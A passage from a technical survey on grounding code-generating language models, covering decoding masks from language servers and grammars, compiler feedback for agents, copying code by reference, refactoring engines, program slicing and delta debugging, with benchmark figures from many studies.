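| `get_total` | 6.4 | 67.4 | 27.8 |
| `get_date` | 1.6 | 16.8 | 7.0 |
| Other invented names | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |

The mask removes the invented names, but the most likely result is now `get_total`, which is a real method but the wrong one. Without the mask, the model gave the correct method, `apply_discount`, more than twice the probability of `get_total`. The order changes because the model has already generated `get_` when the mask blocks the most likely ending. Masking divides a name's original probability by the Z of every step, which gives 0.064 ÷ (0.95 × 0.10), or about 0.67, for `get_total`, but only 0.15 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.16, for `apply_discount`.

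### Lists from a language server

The list of real names often comes from a language server, a program that analyses a project in the background for a code editor. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes the common protocol, introduced by Microsoft, that lets an editor query any such server for a function's definition, its documentation or every place that uses it.

*Guiding Language Models of Code with Global Context using Monitors* (Agrawal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) proposed monitor-guided decoding, which uses a language server's suggestions to mask the model's next-token choices. Whenever the model writes a dot after an object, a monitor queries the server for that object's fields and methods. After each new token, the monitor drops the names that no longer match, and it switches off when the name is complete. The server analyses the whole project, including code generated by build tools, which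 may not be in the repository's files. If the server returns no names, the system abandons the attempt.

The researchers tested this on 1,420 methods from 100 Java repositories that became public after the models' training. With six attempts per task, SantaCoder, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, produced code that compiled in 60.0 percent of cases without the monitor and 73.0 percent with it. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, with 175 billion parameters and no monitor, reached 62.7 percent, though its code still followed the original programmer's sequence of names more closely. Adding relevant code to SantaCoder's prompt raised its compilation rate to 66.4 percent without the monitor, and using both raised it to 78.1 percent.

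A language server can suggest wrong names or miss right ones, especially in unfinished code. The guarantee is only as good as its list.

Mündler and colleagues extended the idea from names to data types. In one of their TypeScript examples, a model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` needs text. Their system searches for operations that turn a number into text and steers the model to `num.toString()`. On two sets of short programming problems, enforcing the type rules removed 75.3 and 52.1 percent of compilation errors. Enforcing syntax alone, even perfectly, would have removed 9.0 and 4.9 percent.

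The gain in correct programs was much smaller, because most programs already compiled. For the strongest model, Qwen2.5 32B, the share of correct programs rose from 79.6 to 81.8 percent on one set and from 76.3 to 76.6 percent on the other. Generation took about 40 to 50 percent longer. Some compilation errors remained because the model never finished the program. When the mask stopped CodeLlama 34B from calling a nonexistent `sort` on a number, it generated `toString` instead and then kept adding text operations until it reached its output limit.

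### MARIN

*Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes MARIN, a system that combines a mask with better context. In an initial test on 200 pieces of code from a Huawei project, four models had an average hallucination rate of 12.75 percent on calls to outside libraries and 85.25 percent on calls to the project's own code. When the prompt listed the valid methods, the rate on the project's own code was still 44 percent.

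MARIN completes one method call in a Java function:

1. Static analysis finds the methods that are valid at that position, the functions that the unfinished code already calls, and the files it imports.
2. MARIN reduces each imported file to a skeleton of class definitions, fields and function signatures, and puts all of this in the prompt.
3. It splits each valid method's name into tokens and builds a prefix tree. It includes the object in front of the name when it does this, because `willReact` alone starts with a different token from the `willReact` in `reaction.willReact`.
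4. It records whether each method takes arguments.
5. As the model writes, the mask permits only the branches of the tree. After the name, it permits empty brackets if the method takes no arguments, and the start of an argument list if it does.

In the paper's main example, the correct call is `reaction.willReact()`. CodeLlama 7B wrote `isReacting()` when given only the unfinished function and `getReact()` when also given similar code from the project. Neither method exists. With MARIN, it wrote `willReact()`. The mask alone might not have been enough, because the valid methods included `getCurrentActivity()`, and a model that had started with `get` could have written that instead.

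The benchmark has 416 calls from 98 Java projects created between mid-2023 and mid-2024. Of these, 221 are in the first half of their function and 195 in the second. The comparison methods were a prompt with similar code and De-Hallucinator, which writes a draft, looks up real functions related to it and tries again. The table gives averages over six CodeLlama and DeepSeekCoder models, in percent:

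| Method | Exact match, early calls | Hallucination rate, early calls | Exact match, late calls | Hallucination rate, late calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished function only | 25.4 | 69.7 | 25.4 | 66.7 |
| Similar code in the prompt | 38.5 | 55.9 | 36.0 | 54.5 |
| De-Hallucinator | 32.7 | 62.1 | 28.7 | 63.0 |
| MARIN | 76.2 | 17.3 | 67.4 | 12.0 |

Most of the improvement came from the context. With MARIN's full prompt, turning on the mask raised the exact-match rate by 9.1 points for early calls and 11.3 points for late ones, about a fifth and a quarter of the respective total gains over prompting with just the unfinished function. The whole system, including the mask, added only about 0.02 seconds per call. On 109 calls from Huawei's internal projects, MARIN raised the exact-match rates of two company models from 13.6 percent to 60.9 and 58.2 percent.

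The mask is supposed to make nonexistent methods impossible, yet a hallucination rate of 12 to 17 percent remains. This rate seems to include real methods that were the wrong choice, because it is usually close to 100 percent minus the percentage of calls with the correct name.

### Grammars from documentation

Python makes it harder to know what type an object has, so Miranda-Pena and colleagues tried a simpler source of names, the documentation attached to each function in a library. Their program converts this documentation into a grammar, a set of rules for permitted text. The model can write anything until it writes an import or a library's name, such as `np.` for NumPy. It can then use only the functions, arguments and constants in the grammar.

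They compared three small models with and without the grammar. Invented features here are programs that failed with one of the study's four error types. All figures are percentages, without → with the grammar:

| Benchmark and model | Invented features | Programs that ran | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000, Gemma 2 2B | 10.4 → 12.6 | 47.2 → 46.2 | 5.9 → 6.3 |
| DS-1000, Granite 3B | 10.4 → 6.7 | 33.6 → 36.3 | 8.9 → 6.5 |
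| DS-1000, Qwen3 8B | 6.7 → 6.6 | 70.1 → 61.5 | 34.2 → 29.9 |
| Odex, Gemma 2 2B | 5.4 → 4.8 | 49.4 → 41.7 | 23.5 → 20.8 |
| Odex, Granite 3B | 8.9 → 8.2 | 46.3 → 45.9 | 18.0 → 18.6 |
| Odex, Qwen3 8B | 6.0 → 4.4 | 57.1 → 50.0 | 33.2 → 28.3 |
| BigCodeBench, Gemma 2 2B | 22.2 → 18.1 | 50.6 → 56.3 | 10.0 → 11.5 |
| BigCodeBench, Granite 3B | 18.4 → 21.2 | 58.1 → 54.2 | 16.0 → 12.7 |
| BigCodeBench, Qwen3 8B | 7.6 → 8.2 | 76.0 → 75.4 | 40.9 → 38.5 |

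With the grammar, invented features became less common in six of the nine cases, but fewer programs ran in seven and fewer were correct in six.

The grammar can miss an invented argument to `CountVectorizer` if the program imported it by name, because the later call doesn't include the library's name. It also rejects some correct code, such as `dtype=tf.int32`, because the documentation it uses doesn't specify where `int32` belongs, so the model has to write something else.

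A complete, machine-readable specification works much better. In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) studied code that sends requests to online services such as Slack and Google Calendar. Each service publishes a specification of its addresses, request methods and parameters, which the researchers' program converts into a mask. The mask eliminated illegal addresses, methods and arguments. On 395 synthetic tasks, correct requests rose by an average of 209 percent in one version of the test and 143 percent in the other.

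Putting the relevant part of the specification in the prompt was less reliable. It raised correctness by 113 percent when the model had to write the whole request, but lowered it by 3 percent when the prompt included the address, because models then added unnecessary parameters. Using both methods raised correctness by an average of 332 and 111 percent in these two cases, but several models did worse than they did with neither.

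### When a mask hides a warning

An invented name at least causes an error when someone compiles or runs that line. If the mask replaces it with a real but unsuitable name, the error may disappear while the code stays wrong.

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, in which the code should compute the rank of a matrix. The model gave a probability of 57.44 percent to `torch.matrix_rank`, which PyTorch 2.0 no longer has, and 19.21 percent to its replacement, `torch.linalg.matrix_rank`. With a mask, the most likely name was `torch.matrix_power`, which raises a matrix to a power. Its probability rose from 0.20 percent to 57.70 percent. As with `get_total`, the model had already written the start of the name when the mask blocked the rest.

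Miranda-Pena and colleagues found a similar case in a request for a horizontal stem plot, a chart with a line from the axis to each point. Without the grammar, the model used a parameter that doesn't exist. With the grammar, it used three valid parameters that style the lines and markers, but none of them makes the plot horizontal.

MARIN's results suggest that a model restricted to real names can still often choose the wrong one when it has little context. When the prompt contained only the unfinished function, the mask lowered the hallucination rate on early calls by 16 percentage points, to about 54 percent. If the mask worked as described, nearly all of the remaining hallucinated calls were to real methods that were wrong for the task.

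Mündler and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how often a correction helps. For two of their larger models, 47 programs compiled only because of the mask, of which 32 were correct and 15 were not. The mask therefore turned about two-thirds of these compilation failures into correct programs and the other third into programs whose errors are harder to notice. This is worthwhile if the project has thorough tests, which would catch many of the 15, but less so if people treat successful compilation as a sign that the code is right.

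AdapTrack reduces the problem by backtracking. When the mask has blocked most of the probability, it recalculates the probability of the earlier tokens and may go back and replace them. In the PyTorch example, the probability of starting with `matrix` drops from 60.46 to 0.55 percent, so the model will almost certainly try another beginning. Li and colleagues tested this on 1,000 real files that use old TensorFlow functions. Qwen2.5 Coder 7B wrote the right name on its first attempt in 21.7 percent of cases without a mask, 35.6 percent with an ordinary mask and 49.3 percent with backtracking. Even with backtracking, about half of the names were valid but wrong.

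A system could also use a low Z as a warning. At the second step of the `order` example, Z is only 0.10, so 90 percent of the model's probability was on names that don't exist. An editor could highlight every call with such a low value. It could also let the model stop and report that no suitable method exists, since the mask otherwise forces it to choose one even when none fits.

If the list is accurate, the mask guarantees that the name exists. It doesn't ensure that the name is the right one, that the arguments have sensible values, or that the surrounding logic comes from the source. A model could write an entirely new function out of real calls and every token would pass, but in an extraction task like Gistify, that function would still be hallucinated.

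### Feedback for agents on closed models

Masking requires access to the model's probabilities at every step, but providers of closed models usually return only the chosen tokens. Mündler and colleagues point out that providers could apply the masks themselves, as some already do to guarantee valid JSON. If they don't, a program can check the code only after the model has written it, then send any errors back to the model.

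Giving a model a compiler as a tool can remove many invented names. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026), it reduced errors from undefined references, such as calls to functions that don't exist, by 86.8 percent. But the compiler only helps if the agent uses it. Du, Ou and colleagues (2026) studied three recent open-weight models in *Trellis* and found that 24 to 37 percent of attempts introduced a compilation error. Between 30 and 74 percent of those attempts still had errors at the end, and in some of them the agent had never compiled the faulty file.

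Some systems check the code automatically. *openJiuwen* (2026) describes an agent system that sends the language server's error messages to the model after each relevant edit, removing duplicates and limiting the number of messages. Trellis runs the compiler while the model is still writing. When it finds an error, it restarts generation from an earlier point in the code, adds a comment about the mistake and blocks the token that completed the mistake. The share of files that compiled rose from 84.4 to 94.9 percent for the weakest model and from 96.3 to 98.9 percent for the strongest. For the same two models, the share of tasks fully solved rose only from 11.2 to 12.6 percent and from 31.3 to 32.6 percent, differences that could be due to chance. Trellis needs control over generation, so it wouldn't work with most closed models.

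Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested feedback on code from closed models by asking o3-mini to repair programs that had failed. With Pyright's report, the share of GPT-4's DS-1000 programs that ran rose from 76.8 to 82.1 percent, and the share that were correct from 47.7 to 48.7 percent. A type checker's report doesn't help much if it misses the real problem, and o3-mini did slightly better without Pyright's, with 85.3 percent of programs running and 49.3 percent correct.

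An agent can also query a language server before it writes code. Xu (2026), in *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, gave three closed Claude models this option. When Claude Opus 4.8 was asked to list every place that calls a given function, all the places it found with the language server were real, but only 76 percent of those it found with text search were. It missed about a third of the calls with either tool. The test covered only five functions from one project. When the models could choose freely, they used the language server for about half of their searches for callers, but for at most 6 percent of their searches for the file to change.

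*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) reports that models corrected invalid commands much more often when the error message listed the valid alternatives than when it only described the error. The test used TextWorld, a text-adventure environment, so the effect on code may differ. In the `order` example, the error for the nonexistent `get_discounted_price` would list the three methods that do exist. The model could then choose the whole name again instead of having to finish one that starts with `get_`, and the log would still contain the invented name.

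## Building the output from exact copies

A model restricted to real names still writes every line itself. In the strictest form of grounding, the model only chooses which code to use, and an ordinary program copies it. The output can't contain an invented line, even if the model chooses badly.

### Copying by reference

Suppose an agent has to extract the function `total_price` and the tax rate it uses. Instead of writing out the code, the agent could write two references:

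```
copy  shop/settings.py  line 3
copy  shop/pricing.py   lines 8-12
```

A tool then reads those lines from the repository and pastes them into the new file. References are much shorter than the code, so the model has fewer tokens to get wrong. At an error rate of one in 10,000 tokens, 300 tokens of references would be error-free about 97 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for a 2,000-token file.

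Copying by reference also changes the kind of error a model makes. When the model rewrites code, it can make a plausible mistake, such as writing `continue` for `break`. A mistaken reference instead copies the wrong lines from a real file, or fails because the file doesn't exist.

An exact copy is still wrong if the model points to the wrong lines. If it writes "lines 8-11", the copied function loses its `return` line. A name such as `shop.pricing.total_price` is safer than line numbers, because a parser can find where the function begins and ends. Line numbers can also shift when someone edits the file, so a reference should include the commit.

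The coding agent in *SWE-Edit* (2026) uses references when it reads files. A helper model looks through a file and returns only pairs of line numbers for the relevant passages, so it cannot misquote them. A separate model still writes the edits.

### How often models change code they should keep

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, took 400 short Python functions, put one or two small bugs into each, and asked models to fix them. Since the researchers had made the bugs, they knew the minimal fix for each function, which never touched more than two lines. To fix one single-line bug, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks and conversions that no test required. The one-line fix passed the same five tests.

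They measured unnecessary editing as

excess = d(model's version, buggy version) − d(correct version, buggy version)

Here d is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. If a function has 100 tokens and the fix replaces one, a model that replaces 20 has an excess of 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. The average excess over 50 model configurations was 0.195, counting only repairs that passed the tests.

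Adding the words "but keep as much of the original code as possible" lowered the excess for all 50, to an average of 0.131, and raised the share of successful repairs by 2.3 percentage points. The excess fell from 0.299 to 0.159 for GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, but hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.7 because its edits were already small. The researchers also examined 100 large edits without knowing which model made them. Of the clear cases, 82 percent contained unnecessary changes and the rest were valid alternative fixes.

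In *CROCODIL* (2026), four open-weight models editing Rust code changed other models' code more than their own in 14 of 16 pairings. Prompting did not consistently reduce the size of the edits, but training one model to make smaller edits roughly halved their size. Small open-weight models did respond to the instruction in Zhu and colleagues' test, so model size alone doesn't explain why the results differ. The Rust tasks came from pull requests (proposed changes to a project), where it may be less obvious how much of the code has to change.

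Restructuring code can also alter its behaviour. When GPT-4o, now an old model, restructured Python classes in *From Human to Machine Refactoring* (2026), the average test pass rate was 84.4 percent. *REFINE* (2026) reports that only 57.1 percent of refactored outputs kept their critical assertions and failure calls. The count was exactly 257 out of 450 for each of three model configurations, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the figure may have more to do with the test material or the detection rule than with the models.

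No published experiment seems to give an agent the same extraction task with and without a copying tool. The nearest evidence is Laban and colleagues' study of document edits, in which file and code-execution tools lowered four models' scores by an average of 6 points (3 for GPT-5.4). But the models often still wrote files out, and the researchers had excluded tasks that a short program could do. The result is weak evidence about copying by reference, except that it shows offering a tool isn't enough if the model can ignore it. To guarantee exact copies, the tool has to be the only way to add code.

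Such a tool would eliminate one common error in Gistify, where the agent altered the test function even when its text was in the prompt. The tool would paste an exact copy instead.

### Edit tools that require an exact match

Many coding agents already have a tool that partly does this, by requiring an exact copy of the code to be replaced. *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (2025) describes a typical one, which takes a file path, the old text and the new text. The old text must match the file exactly, including spaces and line breaks, and the edit fails if there is no match or more than one. To change one of several `return price` lines, an agent therefore has to quote some of the surrounding code as well.

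This catches an agent that misremembers the file, but it checks only the old text. Suppose the agent moves a function by deleting it from one file and writing it into another. The tool checks the text quoted for deletion but not the new copy, so it would miss a `break` that has become a `continue`. A move command would prevent this by finding the quoted text, cutting it from the first file and pasting the same characters into the second.

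### Refactoring engines

Code editors have for years had commands that restructure code by fixed rules, such as moving a method to another class and updating every call to it. The part of the editor that carries out these commands is called a refactoring engine. Before making a change, it checks preconditions, for example that the moved method can still reach the data it needs. The engine doesn't choose which method to move, so a language model can make that choice.

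*EM-Assist* (Pomian, Bellur and colleagues, 2024) applies this division of labour to long methods that a programmer wants to split. *Together We Go Further* (2024) defines a suggestion as a name for the new method and the first and last lines to extract. The tool collects suggestions from the model several times, adjusts their boundaries and discards any suggestions that fail the checks of the editor, IntelliJ IDEA. It ranks the rest by how often the model suggested them. When the programmer picks one, IntelliJ does the extraction. On 1,752 methods, the tool rejected 76.3 percent of the suggestions, 57.4 percent because they were invalid and 18.9 percent because they were useless, such as extracting the whole body of the method.

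Batole, Bellur and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs, IDEs, and Semantic Embeddings for Automated Move Method Refactoring*, did the same for moves between classes. They first gave GPT-4o the code of one class at a time and asked which methods belonged elsewhere. It made 2,016 proposals:

| Proposal | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The target class doesn't exist | 793 | 39% |
| The class exists, but the move isn't possible | 443 | 22% |
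| The move would require other changes too | 371 | 18% |
| Valid | 409 | 20% |

Batole and colleagues call all the invalid proposals hallucinations. Under the stricter definition used here, only the 39 percent that name a nonexistent class clearly qualify, since the others are bad plans for real code. The model had no access to the rest of the project, which makes invented class names more likely. For a method called `resolvePolicy` in the search engine Elasticsearch, it suggested the nonexistent classes `PolicyResolutionService` and `PolicyUtils`.

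The tool MM-Assist gives the model a short list of real classes, and the editor filters out impossible moves. The researchers tested it on moves that developers had actually made. For methods that work on an object in a small class, the right method and destination were among the first three suggestions in 80 percent of cases, compared with 58 percent for GPT-4o alone. In large classes, the figures were 36 and 8 percent. For static methods, which can go almost anywhere in a project, MM-Assist's figure was only 15 to 18 percent. Filtering prevents moves to classes that don't exist, but choosing the right one among thousands of real classes is still hard.

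*Multi-Agent Coordinated Rename Refactoring* (2026) takes a similar approach to renaming. If a developer renames something from "Join" to "Query", agents look for related names and may propose changing `joinHint` to `queryHint`. If the developer accepts, the editor's own rename command makes the change.

Engines can have bugs too. *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (2026) is about finding cases where these tools change what a program does. But an engineer can fix a faulty rule once and the fix applies to every future move, whereas a model's copying errors vary from run to run.

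### Working out which code to copy

A move concerns code that someone has already identified. Extraction also requires finding everything that this code depends on. Take this small program, in which `total_price` is the function to extract:

```python
import logging
TAX_RATE = 1.2
SHIPPING = 5

def with_shipping(price):
    return price + SHIPPING

def total_price(price, discount):
    assert price >= discount
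    logging.info("Applying discount")
    price = price - discount
    price = price * TAX_RATE
    return price
```

Program slicing keeps only the code that can affect a chosen value. *Mantis* (2010), a paper on predicting program performance, defines a static slice as a smaller program that runs and gives the same value as the original at the chosen point for every input. A slicer works backwards from that point along data and control dependencies. A line has a data dependency on any line that sets a value it uses, and a control dependency on any line that determines whether it runs.

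The slice for the value that `total_price` returns contains the tax rate, the function's definition, the discount and tax calculations, and the `return` line. It leaves out shipping and logging. The `assert` line doesn't change the price, but the later lines run only if it succeeds, so a slicer keeps it only if it treats a possible crash as a control dependency.

Static analysis has to include every dependency that might exist. Dynamic slicing narrows these down by running the program. *Dynamic Slicing by On-demand Re-execution* (2022) starts with a static list of lines that may have written a value, then reruns the program to see which ones wrote to the value's memory address. The slice is smaller but depends on the inputs used.

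A coarser method follows the call graph, which records which functions call which others, and copies whole functions. *R2E* (Jain, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) defines the dependency slice of a function f as every function that f calls and every global variable that it uses, directly or indirectly. In the example, the slice includes `TAX_RATE` but not `SHIPPING` or `with_shipping`. It also keeps the `assert`, because the method never removes lines from inside a function.

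Jain and colleagues give the slice to a model as context for writing tests, and leave the function itself in its repository. *REPOST* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2025) instead builds a separate script that runs alone. It collects a function's dependencies from the call graph, then has a model such as GPT-4o combine the pieces "with as little editing as possible", so the model writes out code that a program has already found.

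Xie and colleagues checked whether the model had changed the function by comparing its syntax tree, the structure a parser builds from code, with the original's. The trees were identical in 81.7 percent of the examples in their dataset. In the other 18.3 percent, the model had changed the function, even though the functions averaged only 10 to 13 lines. Some changes may have been necessary to make the script run, and a second check found that many altered functions still did the same job. But if a program had pasted in the function and the model had written only the surrounding code, any change to the function would have had to be a deliberate, visible edit.

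### Deleting code until the test fails

Another way to get the necessary pieces is to start with the whole program and remove the rest. Delta debugging, which Andreas Zeller developed in the late 1990s, does this automatically. It deletes part of the program and runs a test. If the behaviour being tested persists, the tool leaves that part out; otherwise, it puts it back. It tries large chunks first and then smaller ones, so it can discard hundreds of irrelevant lines in one run.

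Here is a simplified version that deletes one piece at a time from the program above. The test calls `total_price(100, 10)` and expects 108.

| Step | Piece deleted | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `import logging` | Error, because the function still uses it | Keep for now |
| 2 | `TAX_RATE = 1.2` | Error, because the name is missing | Keep |
| 3 | `SHIPPING = 5` | 108 | Drop |
| 4 | The function `with_shipping` | 108 | Drop |
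| 5 | `def total_price(price, discount):` | Error, because the file no longer parses | Keep |
| 6 | `assert price >= discount` | 108 | Drop |
| 7 | `logging.info("Applying discount")` | 108 | Drop |
| 8 | `price = price - discount` | 120 | Keep |
| 9 | `price = price * TAX_RATE` | 90 | Keep |
| 10 | `return price` | No result | Keep |
| 11 | `import logging`, again | 108 | Drop |

Step 11 is necessary because nothing uses the import after step 7. A final pass over the five remaining lines would find that deleting any of them breaks the test. The result is:

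```python
TAX_RATE = 1.2

def total_price(price, discount):
    price = price - discount
    price = price * TAX_RATE
    return price
```

Every line is an exact copy, because deleting adds no new text. The file would also have a perfect line existence rate, which doesn't count omissions. But the safety check is missing. With a price of 100 and a discount of 150, the original stops with an error, while the extracted version returns −60, so a shop using it might pay the customer.

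The rule that Lee and colleagues set for Gistify is a little safer, since it would keep the `assert`, which runs in the test. But many safety checks take two lines:

```python
if discount > price:
    raise ValueError("Discount too large")
```

With a valid discount, Python evaluates the condition but never reaches the `raise`. Gistify's instructions, read literally, require the agent to delete the `raise`, which leaves the `if` with no purpose.

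The best protection is a second test confirming that a discount of 150 raises an error. That test would fail if the check were deleted. If nobody has written such tests, the deletion tool could require a person's approval before removing assertions, permission checks or lines that raise errors. This would leave some unnecessary code in the file, which seems a minor drawback if someone intends to use the code. For a benchmark or a bug report, where the aim is to reproduce one behaviour, the smaller file may be better.

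### Dependencies that extraction misses

A program may choose which function to call only when it runs. In Python, for example, `getattr(loaders, "load_" + file_type)` finds a function by assembling its name. If `file_type` comes from the user, a static tool can't tell whether to copy `load_csv`, `load_json` or both. Jain and colleagues describe computing a complete dependency slice as "generally an undecidable problem", meaning no program can do it correctly in every case. Their tool relies on simplifying assumptions.

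*Change Impact Recommendation for JavaScript* (2026) lists other hidden connections, such as functions that respond to an event and functions that share data without calling each other. It finds them by recording what happens while the tests run. *Caprese* (2026) uses the same approach, and it misses any dependency that the available tests don't exercise. Extracting a program from an execution trace has the same problem. If the test loads only a CSV file, the extracted program won't include the JSON loader.

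Researchers often leave out difficult cases. Both Jain and colleagues and Xie and colleagues exclude functions that need graphics processors or cloud services, and they discard examples that still don't run. Xie and colleagues kept 7,415 of 17,448 functions for training (42 percent) and 296 of 1,043 for evaluation (28 percent). The evaluation set shrank partly because they required an identical syntax tree and tests that covered every branch. Many of the losses therefore had nothing to do with extraction. More than a quarter of the functions they kept had no dependencies within their repository, which makes them easy to copy.

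This is reasonable for building a dataset, but the success of the remaining examples doesn't show how well extraction works on an arbitrary function. Gistify keeps tests with long execution traces, even though agents did much worse on them.

### New code at the joins

Pieces from different files rarely fit together unchanged. An import may refer to a file that isn't there, or two functions may have the same name. Google's Smart Paste feature deals with this by suggesting changes to imports, variable names and formatting after a developer pastes code. According to *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026), tens of thousands of Google's developers use it daily and accept 45 percent of its suggestions.

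Small repairs can turn into ordinary code generation. *Smart Paste* (2025) reports that some developers paste incomplete code or pseudocode (a rough description of a program) and let the feature convert it to working code. The result may be useful, but it is no longer copied from a source.

One of Xie and colleagues' examples shows that a join can change what exactly copied code does. The original function uses an OpenAI model to classify a question as explicit or implicit. The extracted function is unchanged, but GPT-4o replaced the repository's helper for contacting OpenAI with a mock, a stand-in that makes no real request. It also made up the prompt, "Is the following question explicit or implicit?", followed by the question itself. The mock returns "explicit" whenever the text it receives contains that word. The prompt always contains it, so the mock returns "explicit" for every question.

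The comments in this script label the invented parts as mocks, so nobody should mistake them for the original. Labels are more reliable if the copying tool writes them, because a model could label its own code as copied. An assembled file might look like this:

```python
# COPIED: shop/pricing.py, total_price, commit 4f2a91c
def total_price(price, discount):
    assert price >= discount
    price = price - discount
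    price = price * TAX_RATE
    return price

# NEW: replaces a setting that the shop reads from its database
TAX_RATE = 1.2
```

The tool can compare the copied block with the named commit and reject any later change the model makes to it. A reviewer then has to check the new line, including whether 1.2 is the right rate. If the tool has removed anything from a copied function, such as the logging line here, it should list the removal too, because neither label shows an omission.
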